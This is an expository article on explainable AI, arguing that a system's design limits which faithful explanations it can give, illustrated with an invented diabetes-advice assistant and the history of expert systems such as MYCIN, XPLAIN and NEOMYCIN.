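# How the way an AI system is built limits the explanations it can give

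## What it means to explain an AI system, and how its design could limit the explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that tries to give people understandable reasons for what AI systems do. People want such reasons for loan decisions, medical recommendations and the movements of robots. An engineer may use them to find a fault, or a patient to decide whether to follow advice. The field is older than the present wave of AI. Expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had explanation facilities. Interest revived in the 2010s, when neural networks became powerful and hard to follow, and when European data-protection law raised the prospect of a right to an explanation. An international technical specification, ISO (2025), now describes methods for explaining AI systems' "behaviours, outputs and results" to different stakeholders.

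A common claim in this work is that the way engineers build a system limits the explanations it can give. For instance, a program without goals cannot truthfully explain its output by citing a goal. The claim depends on what counts as an explanation, and researchers disagree about that.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the broadest definition of an explanation: "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". The output is an outcome or an action, such as a refused loan or a list of films. The process includes the design, data and documentation behind the output. This definition sets no standard of quality, so an explanation can be false or unintelligible. Truth and intelligibility are separate requirements.

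*Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) uses a much narrower definition. It defines an explanation of an agent's behaviour as one or more reasons or events, expressed in natural language to communicate the agent's underlying intentions. A reason is a single belief, desire or emotion in the agent's mental state. This definition suits a robot programmed with such states. Applying it to every AI system would settle the dispute by definition, because a system without intentions would have nothing to communicate. The broad definition is therefore a better starting point.

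### One piece of advice, built three ways

An invented case, which is not medical advice, illustrates the differences. A child with type 1 diabetes has a glucose reading of 4.6 mmol/L and has sport within the hour. An assistant on the child's phone displays the message "Eat something before you play." Exercise tends to lower blood glucose, and the advice is meant to prevent a "hypo", an episode in which glucose falls too low. Kaptein's research took place within a similar real project, PAL, which developed a robot and an on-screen avatar to help children manage this illness.

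Suppose that three teams build the assistant.

The first team trains a neural network on past records of glucose readings, meals, times of day and activity. The network uses the child's current data to estimate the risk of a hypo in the next two hours, and the message appears when the estimate passes a cut-off. This is a data-driven model, which means its behaviour comes from parameters that an algorithm fitted to data. It is probably also a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot follow.

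A diabetes nurse and a programmer write the second version as rules. One rule is to advise eating if glucose is below 5.0 mmol/L and sport starts within 60 minutes. (The threshold is invented, like the rest.) A program that reasons with explicit facts and rules like this one is a knowledge-based system.

The third version is a BDI agent, named for its beliefs, desires and intentions. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes beliefs as the agent's information about its environment, desires as the objectives it has to accomplish, and intentions as the course of action it has currently chosen. The diabetes agent believes that glucose is 4.6 and that sport is near, and its goal is to keep the child's glucose out of the low range. It selects a plan that serves this goal and displays the message when it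 carries out the plan. "Belief" and "goal" are names for data structures here and don't imply that the agent has experiences.

The child sees the same five words each time.

### Data-driven and goal-driven explanation

Research on explaining such systems developed in separate communities, which Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) distinguished in *Explainable Agents and Robots*. They use "data-driven explainable AI" for work that explains how the available data led a black-box model to its decision, and "goal-driven explainable AI", or "explainable agency", for work on building agents and robots that can explain their behaviour to a lay user. They drew the distinction because earlier surveys had dealt mostly with data-driven work. From an initial 303 papers, they selected 62 for review, all published between 2008 and 2018.

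Other researchers adopted the terms. Sado, Loo and colleagues organised a second large review, *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2021), around them. In *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* (2021), Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman credit the split to Anjomshoae and colleagues and note an alternative pair of names, perceptual and cognitive.

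The division between data-driven and goal-driven explanation describes research, however, and doesn't sort AI systems well. The data-driven half is defined by a kind of system, and the goal-driven half by a kind of purpose and audience. A rule-based diabetes assistant has no obvious place in either, because it is not a black box and has no goals. The halves also overlap, since a system that learns everything it does from data can still belong to the goal-driven literature. Anjomshoae and colleagues included agents that use machine learning to update their knowledge. Sado and colleagues sort goal-driven agents into deliberative ones, which plan ahead with a symbolic model of the world, reactive ones, which respond to a stimulus without such a model, and hybrids. They count agents that learn by model-free reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) as reactive.

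### Type and level

Two explanations of the same action can differ in how abstract they are and in the kind of thing they cite, which is called their type. In an example from Sado and colleagues, a boy opened a window because he believed someone was outside (a belief) or because he wanted to see who was there (a goal). Kaptein has an example closer to the diabetes case, in which a child asks why the application keeps asking quiz questions about hypos. The answer might cite the aim of educating the child together with the belief that a quiz is the best way to do that, or it might cite the hope that the child will learn something. Other types cite a rule, or the influence of an input on the output, which techniques such as Shapley values express as a number.

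Yan and colleagues distinguish three levels of abstraction for explanations, with an implementation level for developers, a design level for software architects, and a domain level for end users. Their example is a toy robot that fetches beer, has to respect a daily limit, and one day refuses a request. At the domain level, the explanation is that the robot could not satisfy the request given the limit. At the design level, the agent had adopted the goal that its owner should have a beer, found no applicable plan for reaching it, and used a plan called "too_much_beer" to handle the failure. At the implementation level, a log records reasoning cycles, plan options and internal actions, including the one that assembled the text of the refusal. The vocabulary changes so much between levels that the log ends by recording the goal as achieved, although the owner has no beer. Presumably the interpreter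 marks a goal as achieved once its failure plan has run.

Two functions connect the levels, each of which has its own set of events. A function ρ maps an event to the events on the same level that explain it, and a function b maps it to the events one level down from which it derives. Yan and colleagues require explanations to be consistent across levels. If y explains x at the design level, so that y is in ρ(x), then every implementation event in b(y) must belong to the explanation of every implementation event in b(x). For example, the adoption of the goal can explain the robot's action at the design level only if the corresponding log entries are linked in the same way. A higher-level explanation may therefore omit detail, but it may not add a cause that is missing from the level below. Their prototype covers only the implementation and design levels. The domain level, which a child or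 a parent would need, requires someone to supply domain knowledge that the logs do not contain.

Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) use "levels" in a different sense in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*. They adapt a scale that animal behaviour researchers use for the intentions behind an act. A vervet monkey's alarm call, for example, may be a reflex or may express a belief about a predator.

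- A reactive, or zero-order, explanation cites the inputs the system was responding to. In the diabetes case these are the reading of 4.6 and the sport session.
- A disposition, or first-order, explanation cites an internal state such as a goal or belief. The agent had the goal of preventing a hypo.
- A social, or second-order, explanation cites a model of someone else's mind. The agent's model of the child predicted that the child meant to skip the snack.
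- A cultural, or nth-order, explanation cites what others expect of the system. The message came after the lesson because people expect phones to stay silent during it.

They also add a meta-explanation, which describes how the system generated its explanation. The scale sorts explanations by what they cite, so it classifies them more by type than by level of abstraction. Dazeley and colleagues argue that most AI systems are purely reactive and can therefore support only zero-order explanations.

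### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it cites what actually produced the behaviour, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the children in the training records mostly had football on Tuesdays, and the network's risk score is high today mainly because it is Tuesday afternoon. The assistant adds to its message: "because your glucose is 4.6 and you have sport soon." Any parent would accept that, and it may be the right reason to eat, but it is not the main reason the score is high. A printout of the network's parameters would have the opposite fault, since it would be accurate but nobody would find it convincing.

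Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, did much to establish this vocabulary, and they think that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. They say the common technique of training a separate text generator on human-written explanations invites this problem, because the output will resemble human explanations but nothing ties it to the model's decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explicitly defines plausibility as being convincing whether or not the model was correct.

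Usefulness doesn't show that an explanation is true either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their performance would improve, although every explanation was false. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of a decision from the accuracy of its explanation, which people often confuse. A system can give a false explanation for a correct decision or accurately explain how it reached a wrong one.

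*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) defines faithfulness semi-formally. A learning algorithm L produces decisions, an interpretation I is a function that returns some representation of L's logic, and faithfulness is the degree to which the logic in I resembles the logic in L. The two can be practically identical for a small decision tree. Nobody has a deep network's logic in readable form to compare with the interpretation, so researchers rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the supposedly important inputs to see whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

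Jacovi and Goldberg also propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. An interpretation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, and a critic who searches long enough will find an input on which the two diverge. Simplifying is not a fault in itself. Phillips and colleagues allow that a short explanation may suit its audience while leaving out much of the process. For example, "Your glucose is a bit low for sport" leaves out a lot but may still be faithful.

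A system with a readable design can still give an inaccurate explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other, and the beer robot shows why. Its refusal message cites a limit of ten beers a day, but the code that Yan and colleagues print refuses only when the number already consumed is greater than ten, so the robot would allow an eleventh. A programmer wrote the message as fixed text with a slot for the limit, and the wording does not quite match the condition in the code.

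### The argument that implementation limits explanation

With these terms in place, the central argument takes a few lines.

1. A faithful explanation cites only what helped produce the behaviour.
2. The implementation determines what that was.
3. Nobody can cite a cause without being able to identify it in terms the user understands.

Therefore the implementation limits which faithful explanations are possible.

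People who program agents already accept something like this. Anjomshoae and colleagues write that the agent's AI model determines how a system generates explanations. In a short 2026 version of their article, under the same title, Yan and colleagues call explainability "strongly influenced" by the architecture and the programming language, because explanations have to use the abstractions these provide. They also suggest, though, that their framework could extend to agents that run on language models, with a layer of cognitive concepts on top. This raises the question of whether such a layer would report causes or only supply a convenient vocabulary.

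The premise about faithfulness is close to a definition. It requires an explanation to cite only factors that played a part in what it explains, but the explanation can leave some of them out.

The premise about implementation implies that two systems can behave identically for different reasons, but much research on faithfulness has proceeded as if they cannot. Jacovi and Goldberg identify in this literature, without defending it, what they call the Model Assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If the three teams tuned their assistants until they agreed on every possible input, the Model Assumption would imply that the assistants shared one reasoning process and that a method that explained them differently was unfaithful. By the argument above, a method that explained them alike would be the suspect one, because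 a fitted parameter, a written rule and a stored goal are different causes.

The remaining premise concerns the user and the level of explanation the user needs. A developer can identify a cause in a log that a child would not understand. The explanations an implementation allows therefore depend partly on who is asking, and on the tools available for translating low-level details into higher-level terms.

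The argument does not show that a system's design limits the plausible explanations it can give. Any of the three teams could add the line "because I want you to stay safe", and the child could not tell which version, if any, had something like a goal behind it. Giving no explanation does not avoid the problem, because people readily treat a machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, a habit of prediction that the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. Anjomshoae and colleagues warn that when a robot's behaviour goes unexplained, users make up their own explanation, which need not match anything inside the system.

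### Three ways an explanation can be unavailable

Some explanations may be unavailable because the system lacks the states they would cite. The rule-based assistant has no hope that the child will enjoy the match, so inspecting it will not reveal one. Dazeley and colleagues hold that the same is true of goals in ordinary predictive models, such as decision trees, regressions and convolutional networks. They say these models have no motivations beyond the general need to make a prediction, so asking about their motivations is "relatively meaningless". Their list of models dates from 2021 and does not include language models. They add that many goal-directed systems have a single goal that an engineer fixed in advance, so citing it tells the user little.

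In other cases the state exists but nobody can read it. The trained risk model might contain an internal pattern that tracks, for example, a light lunch followed by hard exercise, and this pattern might have raised the score. If so, an explanation could correctly cite it as a cause. But the pattern consists of activity spread over many unlabeled units, and the engineers may not know it is there. Better tools for inspecting the model could make the pattern readable without changing the model.

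Lastly, the designers may have known the reason and not recorded it. Suppose the child asks the rule-based assistant why the threshold is 5.0 and not 4.5. The nurse had a reason, perhaps a guideline or experience with other children, but the program contains only the number. Verhagen and colleagues call the reasons for a system's development and the choices of its designers "outward" elements, as distinct from "functional" elements such as goals, beliefs and decisions, and they think a system should be able to explain both. Designers can easily prevent this gap by writing the reason down while they still know it. The case complicates the argument, though, because the nurse's reason never runs as part of the program. It shaped the rule, and the rule produced the advice, so whether the reason "helped produce the behaviour" depends on how far back one traces the causes.

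A competent reader can usually tell which of these gaps is the problem in a program that people wrote by hand. In a trained network, a goal that does not exist looks the same from outside as one that nobody has found. Dazeley and colleagues assume that the goal does not exist. That assumption is reasonable for a risk model with a handful of inputs and one output number, but much less obviously right for a network with billions of parameters.

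## Rule traces and justifications in knowledge-based systems

A program that people wrote as rules is the most favourable case for faithful explanation. People can read its rules before anyone asks a question, and the program can keep a record of the rules it applies, called a rule trace. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, describe the explainable systems of the 1970s and 1980s as largely attempts to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words. The best known is MYCIN, which a Stanford University group built to help physicians identify the bacteria causing a serious infection and choose antibiotics.

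### Backward chaining, WHY and HOW

MYCIN reasoned by backward chaining, in which a program starts from the question it has to settle and finds the rules whose conclusions bear on it. It then checks the conditions of those rules. A condition whose truth is still unknown becomes a new question, and the program repeats the process. The search ends at questions that only the user can answer.

Suppose the nurse and the programmer split their diabetes rule into three smaller ones:

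1. If sport starts soon and glucose is low for sport, advise eating.
2. If a session is planned within the next 60 minutes, sport starts soon.
3. If the glucose reading is below 5.0 mmol/L, glucose is low for sport.

The main goal is to decide whether to advise the child to eat. Only rule 1 applies to that goal, so the program checks its first condition, whether sport starts soon. Rule 2 can determine this from the time of the next session, so the program prompts the child for it. The child enters a session that starts in 40 minutes. The program then checks the second condition of rule 1, finds rule 3, and prompts for a glucose reading.

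Instead of entering a number, the child can type WHY. In MYCIN this word had one fixed meaning, roughly "why do you want this information?" The program finds the rule that needs the reading and the goal that rule serves, and prints both. Here the goal is to determine whether glucose is low for sport, and under rule 3 it is low if the reading is below 5.0. A second WHY moves up to the next goal, which is to decide whether to advise eating. The program has already established that sport starts soon, and under rule 1 the only other condition is low glucose. A third WHY finds no higher goal.

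HOW traces the reasoning in the opposite direction. After the child enters 4.6 and the advice appears, asking HOW about the advice shows rule 1 and its two conditions. Asking HOW about the low glucose shows rule 3 and the reading. The trace stops at the reading because the child entered it.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a real MYCIN consultation in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. When MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the patient acquired an infection in hospital, the physician types WHY. The program prints that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism. It also lists the facts already established, that the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a staining result) and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). Under rule 37, if the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight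 or "certainty factor" of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. A second WHY leads up to rule 3, which uses the category to identify the organism. The physician then asks HOW the program established that the organism is facultative, and MYCIN cites rule 27, which had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. For the staining result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

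To produce these answers, MYCIN builds a history tree during the consultation. Each node represents a goal and records the question or rules that the program used to settle it. The program answers WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. The tree also includes the rules that failed and the conditions on which they failed, so a physician can ask why the program did not use some piece of information. The program translates rules into English by filling in templates. MYCIN's builders composed the rules from 60 primitive functions and wrote a template for each function. The program can therefore print a new rule in English without anyone writing an explanation for it, provided that the rule is composed of these functions.

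This design nearly guarantees that the trace is faithful. The text on the screen is a translation of the same stored rule that the program executed, so it cannot stop matching the program's behaviour the way the beer robot's fixed refusal message did. The guarantee doesn't fully cover the rule interpreter, the part of the program that decides which rules to try and when. Scott and colleagues wrote their knowledge of the interpreter into the explanation routines by hand, rather than trying to make the program read the interpreter's code. If somebody had changed the interpreter without updating those routines, some answers about why MYCIN had skipped a rule could have been false.

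### What the trace leaves out

The child who types WHY might instead be asking why a reading below 5.0 counts as low. MYCIN could not interpret the question that way. Randall Davis, who developed its explanation facility, had pointed out that the program lacked the knowledge to answer it.

William Clancey ran into this gap soon after joining the project. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that one short rule about the antibiotic tetracycline seemed so puzzling in 1975 that it prompted an essay on why it was hard to understand. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the edited version of a 1983 article containing the fullest analysis, gives the rule as an instruction not to prescribe tetracycline to a patient under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but neither bones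 nor teeth appear in the rule. MYCIN could apply the rule correctly in every case and print it on request, and the trace would be faithful, but a medical student would learn nothing about why the rule is right.

A rule's justification is the domain knowledge that explains why the rule is right. It is useful for more than teaching. A physician who knows that a drug is withheld from young children because it stains their teeth also knows when to break that rule, since a stained tooth matters less than an infection that could kill the child. MYCIN could make that exception only if somebody had written it in advance.

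Clancey discovered how much was missing while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. Some rules need very little justification. For example, the rule that a male patient is not pregnant states a fact about the world, and other rules follow from definitions or from the identifying properties of a class of bacteria. Causal rules are harder to justify because the chain of reasons has no natural end. Justifying the tetracycline rule leads from teeth to bones to the chemistry of the drug, and eventually to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something they already accept, such as the idea that discoloured teeth are undesirable.

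A convincing justification can be false. To remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis, medical students learned to think of bacteria eating the glucose. Biological research has discredited this explanation, though Clancey notes that it still works as a memory aid. A program that stored it would give a plausible but biologically false justification for a sound rule.

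The trace also hides what Clancey calls strategy, the plan that determines the order of goals and questions. The order of a rule's conditions mattered in MYCIN, even though "A and B" means the same as "B and A" in logic, because the program checked the conditions one by one and stopped when one failed. One rule checks whether the patient is over 17 before checking whether the patient is an alcoholic, so that the physician isn't asked whether a child is an alcoholic. The printed rule shows both conditions as if they were the same kind of evidence.

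The diabetes rules use the same device. Rule 1 checks the sport session before the glucose reading, so on a day without sport the program never asks the child to take a reading. If the programmer swapped the two conditions, the program would give the same advice but ask for many more finger pricks, which neither version of the trace mentions.

Sometimes this produces a baffling explanation. In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weak defences against infection. When the user repeatedly types WHY, MYCIN shows a rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed, and another that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. The direction is medically odd, since steroids are a cause of immunosuppression. The rules make more sense as a way to avoid asking about steroids when a broader question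 has already provided the answer, but the trace shows them as ordinary inferences.

The order of the rules, as opposed to the order of conditions within a rule, usually reflected no medical judgement. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and they were numbered in the order people had entered them. Clancey prints a series of questions on topics including neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, epiglottitis, ear infection and burns. No rule author had planned that sequence. If a student asked why the alcohol question came before the one about burns, the true answer would be that somebody had entered the alcohol rule earlier.

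So a trace can show two orderings of questions in the same way even though one reflects a physician's judgement and the other an accident of data entry. A student who took the sequence of questions as a model of good diagnosis could not tell them apart.

### Generating the program from its reasons

The simplest remedy would be to write a sentence of justification next to each rule. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout calls these sentences canned text. He objects that people can change the text and the code independently, so nothing keeps them consistent. The programmer also has to anticipate every question. Swartout wanted the justification to have a real connection with the code.

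The test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One of them asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was going to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but the program could not have given that answer.

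The program's existing explanations were translations of its code. For a patient with myxedema, a disease of low thyroid function, it reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and had added myxedema to one list and removed it from another. This was accurate, but much of it was bookkeeping that no physician would think of as medicine. The report never plainly stated that the dose was being reduced, and it gave no reason for reducing it. The programmer had needed to know the reason to write the code, but the code could run without it, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

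Swartout's system, XPLAIN, uses an automatic programmer called the Writer to write the advisor and record how it did so. The Writer draws on two separate bodies of knowledge. The domain model contains facts, mostly about what causes what, and the domain principles contain methods for acting on such facts.

1. The Writer starts from an abstract goal, to administer digitalis, and divides it into more specific goals. One of these is to anticipate toxicity.
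2. It looks for a domain principle that serves this goal. The relevant principle is roughly that if some condition adds to a drug's dangerous effects, the program should check for the condition and give less of the drug when it is present.
3. The principle includes a pattern, called the domain rationale, which the Writer compares with the domain model. High blood calcium and low blood potassium both fit. Each makes parts of the heart more likely to set their own pace, which can lead to a fatal disturbance of rhythm, and an excess of digitalis does the same.
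4. For each match the Writer fills in the principle's general method with the particular facts. It now has one goal of checking calcium and another of checking potassium, each with a reduction in the dose.
5. It continues to divide goals until only basic operations remain, such as multiplying two numbers or setting a variable. These operations are the finished advisor.

XPLAIN keeps the refinement structure, which is the tree of goals that leads from the first step to the last. When the advisor asks for a potassium level and the physician types "why", the system locates that question in the tree. It prints the goal of anticipating toxicity, then the causal facts that matched the pattern, and finally the method, which is to reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the physician asks the same about calcium soon afterward, the system gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium.

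XPLAIN makes medical facts part of the implementation by using them as an input to the process that writes the code. If someone deleted the link between low potassium and the heart's rhythm and regenerated the program, the potassium check would presumably disappear. By contrast, the nurse's reason for choosing 5.0 influenced the diabetes program but left no record. A justification taken from XPLAIN's refinement structure can therefore include facts that helped produce the behaviour, one step before the rules shown in a rule trace.

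The justification can still be medically wrong. The Writer takes the facts in the domain model as given, so an error there produces a faulty program and an accurate account of the faulty reason. Stating the facts separately can help expose such errors. Swartout (1983) reports in *XPLAIN* that the old advisor had treated myxedema as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. Its trace accurately described this mistaken reasoning. Myxedema did not fit the domain principle for sensitivities, and a search of the medical literature showed that it instead slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates.

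The diabetes team could copy the method. Their domain model would include the facts that exercise lowers glucose and that low glucose can lead to a hypo. A domain principle would be to check any quantity that a planned activity pushes towards a dangerous range and, if it is already close to that range, to correct it before the activity. An automatic programmer could derive something like rule 1 from these, and the derivation would explain why glucose matters before sport. It would not explain why the limit is 5.0 rather than 4.5 unless the model also included figures for how far an hour of football lowers a child's glucose. Similarly, Swartout's printed examples justify reducing the dose when calcium is high, but they don't explain why the reduction constant is 0.8.

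XPLAIN was also unfinished. It regenerated major parts of the old advisor but not the routines for judging whether a patient was improving, and it could not convey how much a recommendation mattered. For example, if the advisor recommended at 11 p.m. giving a dose in three hours, a nurse who took it literally would wake the patient at 2 a.m., although a few hours make little difference with digitalis.

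Swartout continued this work at the University of Southern California in the Explainable Expert Systems project, with Robert Neches, Johanna Moore and others. They again derived the program and recorded the derivation, but they separated the knowledge more finely, for instance by defining domain terms apart from the methods that use them. Moore and Swartout also worked on how a system could respond when an explanation fails. Their system planned each answer and stored the plan, so that if the user did not understand, it could look up the purpose of the passage and choose another way to achieve it. In his retrospective, Clancey makes a related criticism of the MYCIN work, which he says treated explanation as a transfer from an expert program to an ignorant user when it is closer to a negotiation.

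### Making the strategy explicit

A derivation like XPLAIN's supplies the medical facts behind a step, while other researchers concentrated on the order of the steps. Davis had already given MYCIN meta-rules, which are rules about when to use other rules. One recommends trying rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods when the patient has a pelvic abscess. The meta-rule does not include the principle behind this order, which is to consider common causes first, just as the tetracycline rule does not include the drug's effect on teeth.

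Clancey and Reed Letsinger therefore rebuilt MYCIN's rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which states the strategy in general terms, separately from the medical knowledge. It has a meta-rule for pursuing the common causes of a disease, followed by one for pursuing any unusual causes. A separate classification of diseases records which causes of bacterial meningitis are unusual. When the program pursues one of these, it can cite both the general policy and the medical fact that made the policy apply.

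B. Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Ohio State University pursued the same aim on a larger scale. In their view, expert systems in very different fields perform the same few generic tasks, each with its own strategy. One such task is classification in a hierarchy, where the program first tests a broad category, such as liver disease, and tests for particular liver diseases only if the broad category fits. A programmer who builds a system from these tasks has to name the strategy in the program, so the system can look up why it asked one question before another.

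The answer is faithful, as a rule trace is, because the strategy it cites is the one that controlled the program. However, the same problem also affects NEOMYCIN's meta-rules. Their order makes the program consider diseases at the same level of its classification before more specific ones, but nothing in the program gives the reason for that order. Clancey also compared several other knowledge-based programs of the time and found that none represented the facts that justified its rules.

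### Building a separate argument for the user

The remedies so far base the explanation on the program's own reasoning or on how the program was developed. Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, relied less on both by treating explanation as a complex problem to solve in its own right. They describe the approach more fully in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1992), where they argue that existing explanations suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. A detailed trace helps someone find a faulty rule, but an explanation for a user often has to reorganise the reasoning and add knowledge the program did not use. A second problem solver therefore takes the expert system's conclusion and works out an argument for it.

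In the diabetes case, this second program would receive the advice to eat, the reading of 4.6 and the planned session. It might use its own store of medical facts to explain that football uses up glucose, that the child's level is already near the bottom of the safe range, and that a snack now will keep it from falling too low. A child can follow that better than a list of rule numbers, but the rule-based assistant never used the fact that football lowers glucose.

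The first premise in the previous section was that a faithful explanation cites only what helped to produce the behaviour. The reconstructed argument fails this test. It is a post-hoc explanation, which means that a separate method constructs it after the decision. Post-hoc explanations are usually associated with neural networks that nobody can read, but this one explains a system whose rules can all be inspected. It is meant for users who are not helped by reading those rules.

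Wick and Thompson in effect reply that the user has asked a different question. An engineer wants to know how the program got its answer, while a user wants to know what supports it. In a 1991 review of the field, Southwick similarly distinguishes explaining a piece of reasoning from explaining a fact about the world, as when rain explains why a dog has come in wet. Human experts often give the second kind of explanation even when asked for the first. Clancey observed that physicians frequently could not justify rules they followed, or justified them so slowly and tentatively that they seemed to be working out the reasons on the spot.

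The reply is a reasonable defence of the practice, but it doesn't refute the premise, because it shows only that some useful explanations are not meant to be faithful. Users can be misled when they take an argument for the conclusion as a report of how the program reached it. Suppose the programmer types 50 instead of 5.0 in rule 3. The assistant will then advise eating before every session, whatever the reading. When the reading is 4.6, the advice is right and the reconstructed argument is sound, so nothing in the argument would make a parent suspicious. A trace would reveal the error by printing that 4.6 is below 50. When the reading is 14, the second program might fail to find any argument for eating, which would be a useful warning if the designers had arranged to display it.

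The risk depends on how closely the explainer follows the original reasoning. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes an explainer for manufacturing plans that does not use the problem-solving trace. This means such an explainer can explain plans from systems that keep no trace, but cannot show how a particular plan was produced.

Swartout had considered a milder departure from the facts, in which a system first gives a simplified account that is strictly false and corrects it later, as teachers often do. The old digitalis program cut the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, and its successor used a sliding scale. Swartout suggested that a system could explain the threshold version first, as a "white lie", and then describe the difference. The correction is crucial because a user who hears only the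 threshold version would have a false belief about the program.

### An experiment with auditors

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment on whether users prefer a trace or a justification. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system for diagnostic tasks in auditing. The system offered three types of explanation: a trace of its reasoning steps, a justification that gave the grounds for them, and an account of its overall strategy. Ye and Johnson measured how the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions changed. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justification was the most effective type.

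The result fits Clancey's experience that a bare trace leaves people unsatisfied. It is modest evidence, because the study had only 20 participants and used a simulated system in one profession. Ye and Johnson expect the result to hold in fields that resemble auditing, where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are difficult to check.

That last feature should also make designers careful. The experiment measured acceptance, which reflects how plausible an explanation is. Where people can't easily check whether a conclusion is correct, a persuasive justification could make them more likely to accept bad advice as well as good. Justifications persuaded the auditors most, but they also carry the weakest guarantee. A trace comes almost automatically from the rules that ran, while a justification may be canned text, a derivation like XPLAIN's or a separate argument, and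 these can look identical on the screen.

Users tend to skip explanations that take much effort to obtain, so they are more likely to read one that appears unprompted or behind a single link than one that requires a command like WHY. It also helps if the explanation is about the case at hand rather than the program in general.

### The cost of writing it down

Once a program has rules, producing a rule trace takes little extra work, since the same text serves for reasoning and for explanation. Justifications and strategies take more work, and the program will often perform just as well without them, which is probably much of the reason they are missing. When a team has to deliver a working diabetes assistant, recording why the limit is 5.0 does not improve the assistant's advice.

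Recording the reasons for a system's rules takes more work after the rules are written. To turn MYCIN's rules into NEOMYCIN, Clancey's group spent many hours consulting the people who wrote them to work out what individual conditions were for. Even with this help, the group had to draw diagrams of the rule base to discover its overall plan. Swartout considered a program that would recover the reasons from finished code automatically but saw little advantage in it. Such a program would need a domain model and domain principles about as large as XPLAIN's, and it would have to guess which of several possible reasons the programmer had in mind. With that much knowledge available, it looked easier to generate the code from scratch.

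Experts may not be able to supply what the designers need, either. Clancey warned that the work could turn a physician into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge", and by 1993 he doubted that a rule had one correct justification to collect. People can give any number of reasons for and against a rule as circumstances change. He now preferred to think of a justification as a design rationale, a note of what was wrong with the previous version of the rule and how the new one was meant to improve on it. The nurse could write such a note in a minute: "we lowered the limit to 5.0 because at 5.5 the children got so many warnings that they ignored them." The note would be true and useful, but it would contain hardly any physiology.

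Making reasons explicit can make a program more fragile. NEOMYCIN had a general policy of asking broad questions before narrow ones. Clancey points out that the designers could have replaced this policy with the conditions that justify it, such as the physician being in a hurry and the finding being rare. The program would then have needed information about each of these conditions, and it would have stopped applying the policy in cases where nobody had foreseen its use.

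A narrow subject reduces this effort. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared popular expectations of such programs with case studies of real ones and noted that the real programs often succeeded because of their narrow focus. But people add to successful programs. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computer orders, grew to thousands of rules in the 1980s.

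As a rule base grows, it deteriorates in ways that no single trace reveals. In MYCIN, the concept of a "significant" organism came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a culture, because different rule writers had used the term for slightly different purposes. The program's answers remained correct, but explanations that used the term became vague. One rule, on protein in the spinal fluid, was a table that assigned separate weights to bacterial, viral, fungal and tubercular infection for each of five ranges of protein level. Clancey thought that a physician new to MYCIN would need an explanation of why the table was correct before daring to change it. The weights added to the difficulty, because these certainty factors could reflect both how likely a disease was and how dangerous it would be to overlook it.

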